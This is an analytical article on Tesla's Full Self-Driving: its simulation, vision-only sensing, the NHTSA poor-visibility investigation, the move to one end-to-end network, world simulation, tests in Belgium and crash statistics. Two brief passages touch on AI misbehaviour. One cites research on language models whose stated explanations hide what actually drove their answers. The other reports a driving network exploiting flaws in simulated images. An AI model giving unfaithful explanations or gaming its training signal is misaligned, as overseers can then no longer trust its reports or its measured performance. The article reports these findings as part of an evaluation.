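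Artists had built about 2,000 miles of simulated road by 2021, but algorithms generated most of Tesla's simulated training scenes. These algorithms varied the curves, trees, cones and traffic, and other software searched for scenes in which the network failed and generated more like them. Tesla also used customers' clips to recreate real failures in simulation, so that engineers could test whether a new version handled them. By 2021, Tesla had trained the networks in customers' cars on 300 million simulated images with almost half a billion labels.

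To make the images useful, the simulator has to reproduce the camera's noise, motion blur and exposure, and the way the windshield scatters light. It also contains only the objects and behavior that someone has built into it. Tesla later worked on a learned world simulator that generates video directly, without artists or hand-written rules.

### Whether cameras are enough

Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla's vision network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". He did not say what measure he was using. Musk has argued more generally that disagreement between radar and cameras makes driving less safe, because it is unclear which one the car should rely on.

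The argument has some merit. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras miss one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and cause one false alarm per 10,000 miles, that the radar misses one in 100 and causes ten false alarms over the same distance, and that their failures are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one vehicle in 100,000 but has 11 false alarms per 10,000 miles. If it brakes only when both report one, it has almost no false alarms but misses about 11 vehicles in 1,000.

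A better design would weight the sensors according to conditions, relying more on radar in fog. To do that, the car has to detect when its cameras have poor visibility. A car with only cameras also has to detect this so it can warn the driver.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich argues for redundancy across different types of sensors, because the chance of three of them making the same mistake at once is vanishingly small. Extra cameras help less, since fog or dust can affect all of them. In the same article, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University found Tesla's reasons for dropping radar sensible, since cameras are cheap enough to put in every car and their depth estimates had improved a lot.

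Musk seems to have been less absolute in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, describes private messages in which he accepted that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone. He said at the time that no suitable radar existed. The report also says he overruled engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

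False alarms did not obviously decline after the change. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 208* reports that owners' complaints about sudden braking increased rapidly in late 2021, just as Tesla was removing radar. The timing does not prove that the removal caused the increase. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed its investigation in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard.

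### The investigation into crashes in poor visibility

That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a more serious case open about missed hazards. It began in October 2024 with four crashes in which FSD was active and visibility was poor. By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first phase, the case included nine crashes, one of which, in November 2023, was fatal. The second phase, an engineering analysis called EA26002, covers about 3.2 million cars. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

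The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD allegedly fails to detect when its cameras' view is poor and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In 2021, Tesla had presented a similar failure, shown in the snow clip, as solved.

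Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this statement and a list of the cars that have the feature.

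Tesla's data engine depends on finding its system's failures in the fleet, but Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the second phase under the same title, notes that the crash count may therefore be too low for part of the period.

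On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for all material related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. The request covered emails, test records and technical reports, as well as an explanation of how the document relates to design changes. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The document is not public, so outsiders do not know whether Tesla's engineers concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

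In the letter, NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how many such scenes Tesla used to train its visibility detector, and how often the detector is wrong. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound.

The answers were due on 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". The answers may not become public. Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

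The nine crashes are evidence that FSD can fail in poor visibility without warning the driver in time. They don't establish a failure rate, because NHTSA has not published how many miles the cars drove in such conditions. Estimating how much radar would have helped would also require a comparison with similar cars that use it.

### Whether a larger fleet makes a better network

A large fleet helps with finding rare scenes. If a scene occurs once in ten million miles, a company with 500 test cars that each drive 100 miles a day will encounter it about once in 200 days. A million customers' cars that each drive 30 miles a day will encounter it about three times a day. But the cars still need a trigger that recognizes the scene. A trigger based on disagreement between a car's networks will not fire if they all make the same mistake.

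In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". NHTSA asked Tesla whether this is accurate. The conclusion does not follow, because Tesla trains on only a tiny part of what its cars encounter. If the cars averaged 30 miles an hour, the million clips from June 2021 would cover about 83,000 miles. At the post's rate, the fleet would drive that distance in 35 seconds.

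Weinberger expected the benefit of more data to shrink over time, because some situations are unique and a company cannot train for them. Pollefeys thought that making ten times fewer mistakes would take a gigantic effort, and that simply adding more data was "doomed to fail". These were opinions given in 2021, not measurements. If, for example, ten times as much data halved the error rate, reducing it to a tenth at that rate would take about 2,100 times as much data.

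Tesla has not published how its network's performance changes with the number of cars supplying training data. To measure this, the company could train the same network on recordings from 10,000, 100,000 and a million cars and test each version on the same drives.

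## From a separate planner to one end-to-end network

In the system Tesla presented at AI Day 2021, the vision networks produced only the vector space. A separate program, the planner, used it to work out the car's path for the next 10 to 15 seconds. Elluswamy, who led the planning team, said the planner did this in two steps.

The planner first searched among distinct maneuvers. In his example, a car had to change lanes twice to reach a left turn. It could brake hard and change lanes early, or speed up, pass the other cars and risk missing the turn. Small adjustments cannot turn one of these plans into the other, because the plans in between lead to a collision. The planner therefore simulated thousands of maneuvers and picked the best one for safety, comfort and making the turn. This gave it a corridor free of obstacles, and it then smoothed a path through the corridor with small changes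 that reduced a total penalty for factors including closeness to obstacles, travel time and sideways acceleration.

The planner ran the same search for other road users. On a narrow street, it computed two possible plans for an oncoming car, including one in which that car gave way to the Tesla. The Tesla began to pull over because the other car was approaching fast, then drove on when that car gave way.

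Elluswamy used a parking lot to show how a neural network could shorten the search. A standard method called A* explores positions in order of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching position n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. With the straight-line distance to the parking space as h, the search headed directly for the space, got stuck behind parked cars and had to back out. It used 400,000 nodes (positions it examined). Adding a navigation route cut this to 22,000, but the search still ran into each obstacle before going around it. Tesla then trained a network to judge from the whole scene which moves were promising, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in Go. With this guide, the search took 288 nodes.

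That is about 1,400 times fewer than at the start, but the search was not necessarily faster by the same factor, because running a network takes much more computation than measuring a distance. If each node took 100 times as long, searching 288 nodes would take longer than searching 22,000. Elluswamy did not say how long the searches took.

### The switch to one network

In 2021 Tesla still intended to keep a hand-written planner alongside the learned one. Version 12 of FSD replaced it with an end-to-end network. According to *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, a page of personal notes, this version appeared in November 2023 and removed about 300,000 lines of C++. The network was used first for city driving, then for highway driving from the end of September 2024 according to Fortune (2025), or from August according to the notes.

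In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy described a network that takes in camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. The whole network is trained together, so when its steering is wrong, the correction reaches every layer, including the first ones that process the images. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasted this design with those of competitors that separate perception, planning and control.

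The input is enormous. The slides from his 2026 talk, reproduced by 天天值得买 (2026), in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, count one token for each patch of 5 by 5 pixels:

7 cameras × 36 images per second × 30 seconds × 5,000,000 pixels ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens

Tesla adds the other inputs and rounds the total to two billion. Thirty seconds of audio adds only 1.4 million samples, so most of the difference is probably rounding. The network reduces these inputs to two outputs, steering and acceleration. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy called the calculation an illustration and "not the exact configuration".

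Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. Its network has about 10 billion weights, ten times as many as before, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). The article estimates that the car's AI4 computer performs 300 to 500 trillion operations a second, or at most 14 trillion between one set of images and the next. Passing one token through 10 billion weights takes about 20 billion operations, so the computer could process at most 700 tokens per set this way. Seven five-megapixel images contain 1.4 million tokens, so the network must condense the images heavily at an early stage or use only a few of its weights for each token. Tesla has not explained which.

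The release notes describe a new vision encoder, or backbone. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and in Optimus. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something dangerous. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that the company gives no starting figure. Electrek's estimate of 50,000 miles between such interventions would imply about 2,000 miles for the previous version.

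Musk predicted in April 2026 that version 15 would be far safer than human drivers even without supervision, according to Teslarati, but customers still have to supervise it. Electrek notes that he called version 14.3 the "last piece of the puzzle" the same month.

### The arguments for and against

Elluswamy supports the design by arguing that engineers cannot write down how people want a car to drive, that interfaces between modules lose information, and that a single network responds in a fixed time and improves with more data.

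His example for the first claim is a large puddle on a two-way road. If engineers set the penalty for driving through a puddle at 5 and for entering the oncoming lane at 50, the car drives through every puddle. They could lower the second penalty when the road is clear, but they would need more rules for how far the car can see, how deep the water is and how fast the car is going. Tesla's network instead learns from what people did in such situations, and in Tesla's clip the car went around the puddle through the empty oncoming lane.

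However, Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, argued in 2024 that a network trained to imitate people will prefer common mistakes to rare correct behavior. Many drivers roll through stop signs, for example. Tesla can choose which drivers to imitate, and it can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good outcomes in simulation. But Tesla then has to define a good driver or a good outcome, which means specifying some of the values that Elluswamy considers too hard to code.

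The claim about interfaces is plausible. If a vision module outputs only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone. An end-to-end network can use any detail in the images. It can also retain uncertainty that is lost when a module outputs only its best estimate.

Interfaces also have advantages. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who lead Mobileye, showed in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than a modular one. Suppose a decision depends on ten features of a scene, each with ten variants. Separate modules could learn the 100 variants one at a time, while a network that treats every combination as new would face ten billion combinations. This is a worst case, and modern networks often handle combinations they have not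 encountered. Modules also let engineers find out which part failed.

Some designs fall between the two extremes. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi service in the US, describes components that exchange learned features and can be trained together from end to end. The components also exchange a compact list of objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to check the system's decisions while the car drives. This design addresses much of Elluswamy's complaint about lost information. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who reviewed more than 270 papers in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, also count systems with readable intermediate stages as end-to-end, as long as training optimizes the whole system for driving.

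The claim about response time is the weakest of the four. A search can take longer in a complicated scene, while a network of fixed size always performs the same amount of calculation. But engineers can limit a search to a fixed number of nodes. And Elluswamy said Tesla's network can reason in words before it acts when a situation requires it, which takes extra time.

More data helps, but it also gives the network more chances to learn false correlations. Elluswamy's example is a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Chen and colleagues describe a common case in which the network learns to repeat its previous action. If a car waits at a red light for 60 seconds and the network makes 36 decisions a second, staying still is correct 2,159 times and moving off is correct once. A network that always repeats its last action is right 99.95% of the time but never leaves the light.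 More recordings of the same kind do not fix this, so engineers have to give more weight to the moments when something changes, or train the network on the consequences of its own actions.

### Whether the side outputs explain the driving

Tesla addresses the debugging problem by having the network produce outputs besides steering and acceleration. The 2026 slides list occupancy, road users, traffic lights, lanes, speed limits, the probability that road users will interact, and reasons in words. In one example, the planned route leads straight into a construction site. The network's answers to a series of questions are that the car cannot go straight because of the barriers and should turn left because the detour sign points that way.

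These outputs can help locate an error. If the car passes too close to a parked vehicle and the network's 3D reconstruction puts that vehicle half a meter too far away, engineers know what to fix. If the reconstruction is correct, they know only that the mistake lies elsewhere.

A correct output also does not prove that the network used it to drive. Suppose one head marks the lanes and another steers, both using the same features. The steering head might mostly follow the vehicle ahead. The lanes on the screen would be correct, and the car would steer well until the vehicle ahead drove off the road.

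Tesla's own accounts differ on whether the car's control actions depend on the network's other outputs. In October 2025 Elluswamy called everything except the control actions "auxiliary", though helpful for predicting them, and said that the car should not need the explanations to drive in real time. In June 2026 he compared the outputs to "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action" and said they allow guarantees about rare situations. Both statements may be true, because extra tasks can improve the shared features even if the car never uses their outputs, as in the HydraNet. But the outputs can support guarantees only if the action depends on them.

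Explanations in words have the same weakness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Tesla could test its network by changing an intermediate output, for example removing the barriers from the occupancy grid, and checking whether the steering changes, but it has not published such a test.

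Version 15 makes the question more relevant to drivers because its new display, Reality View, shows generated video of the surroundings from a virtual camera above the car. According to Faisal, Elluswamy said the model that steers the car also renders this view. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* that Musk attributes the view to a model with one billion weights. If those weights are separate from the ones that choose the action, the display could show a pedestrian whom the driving part has missed.

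### The world simulator

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem. Recordings have the same limit as shadow mode: they cannot show the results of actions the car did not take, so a network can match them well and still drive badly. Tesla therefore trained a world simulator W, which generates the next camera images from the previous ones and an action. Connected to the driving network π, it forms a loop:

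aₜ = π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the scene, mainly the video so far, and a is the action. Tesla can train W on any driving, good or bad, because W only has to predict the consequences of an action. W generates video for all eight cameras at once, and in one demonstration a person drove through a generated world for six minutes.

Engineers use the loop to replay old failures. In one, FSD passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the simulated replay, a newer version stayed farther away. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, for example by making a neighboring vehicle cut in.

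*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff et al., 2025) describes a similar method from comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system for existing cars. The researchers trained driving networks in two simulators, one that shifts real images to a new viewpoint and one that generates video, as Tesla's does. Both networks learned to recover from their own errors, which a network trained only on recordings did poorly, and both worked in real cars. These results support Tesla's general approach, but comma.ai's system mostly keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from other vehicles. The researchers also had to prevent the network from exploiting flaws in the simulated images that revealed how far the car had strayed from the human driver's path.

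Tesla's simulator could have similar flaws. Elluswamy said the simulator and the driving network can learn from the same dataset, which saves work but means they can share weaknesses. If the data contain few cars sliding on ice, the driving network may handle ice badly and the simulator may generate icy roads on which cars do not slide. Tesla has not published a comparison between simulated results and what its cars later did on the road.

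### New countries: China and Belgium

Elluswamy said in 2026 that Tesla first shipped FSD in China with "literally zero China data", which he offered as evidence that the network generalizes. His clips show a car reversing a long way on a mountain road to let another pass, and backing away from sheep. But Musk had said on an earnings call in January 2025, shortly before the release, that Tesla was training on publicly available videos of Chinese streets to teach the system signs and traffic rules. Elluswamy may have meant that Tesla used no recordings from cars in China.

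The clips mostly show skills that work the same way everywhere, such as avoiding obstacles and judging gaps, but local rules are a harder test. Belgium approved FSD in June 2026, a month after official tests began, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*. In July johanna.be, a Brussels group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, ran its own test. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* that the test covered about 400 kilometers in three days, mostly on slow streets.

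johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections, averaging 44 km/h in those sections. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. The car often recognized the 30 km/h sign and then displayed a limit of 50 km/h. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the displayed limit was wrong in 90% of the zones. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, FSD repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the driver had to stop it several times. It did not display the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets it drove on.

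The group has a cause to promote, and its test was small. But it released annotated videos of some violations and also reported that FSD was generally careful and courteous toward pedestrians and cyclists. These results are consistent with a network that has learned general caution but not Belgian rules. The car often read the sign correctly, so poor vision was not the main problem. The network or its map data did not apply the sign to the streets beyond it.

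The official 5,000-kilometer Belgian test was also meant to examine bicycle streets, according to EVwire. The driver remains responsible, so approval does not mean that the system follows every local rule. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested FSD for more than a year and a half and concluded that it improves road safety if drivers use it correctly, but that it is "not self-driving".

A longer trial in Australia also had mixed results. After using FSD for 100 days, a researcher writing for the University of Queensland (2026) found that it often drove more precisely than a person could. But it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, and it had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

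### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla's main safety evidence is the number of miles its cars drive per major collision. The 2026 slides compare North American driving with FSD to the US average:

| Roads | FSD (Supervised) | US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| Other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
| All | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |

The ratio is higher for all roads combined than for either road type because FSD drives a larger share of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer. The figures imply that highways account for about 64% of FSD miles and 42% of miles in the US average. If both had the same mix of roads, the overall ratio would be about 5.8.

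The US average is also a poor comparison because it includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. Elluswamy gave a fairer comparison in his talk, where he said FSD is twice as safe as manual driving in a Tesla with its active safety features on. Most of the sevenfold advantage therefore disappears when FSD is compared with similar cars.

The remaining factor of two may partly reflect where people use FSD. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a dashboard of its crash studies, that the fleet-wide comparisons separate types of road but do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose that easy miles produce one crash per ten million miles and hard miles produce ten, whether a person or FSD is driving. If 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles are hard, manual driving has 2.8 crashes per ten million miles and FSD has 1.45. FSD then appears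 almost twice as safe, even though its crash rate is the same as manual driving's on equally hard miles.

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, found a large effect of this kind in figures for Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023) starts from Tesla's reports, in which cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only active safety features. Adjusting for the share of highway driving reduced the difference to 10%. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. These results do not apply directly to FSD, which Tesla now compares by road type, but they show how much the choice of comparison matters.

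All these figures describe FSD together with a driver who can take over. They cannot show how often the software would crash alone.

### Robotaxis

Tesla's driverless cars provide more direct but still limited evidence. According to IT之家, Elluswamy said on the second-quarter 2026 earnings call that robotaxis running an early form of version 15 had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities in two states, with no major accident.

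A fleet that had major collisions at the US average rate for roads other than highways, one per 505,000 miles, would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The record is therefore consistent with driving no safer than average. At the 95% confidence level, it rules out only rates above roughly one major collision per 127,000 miles. Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, more than 300 times as many.

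NHTSA is also reviewing a petition about whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, Faisal reports. Version 15 is supposed to choose more suitable speeds there, but Tesla has not said whether the change is related to the petition.
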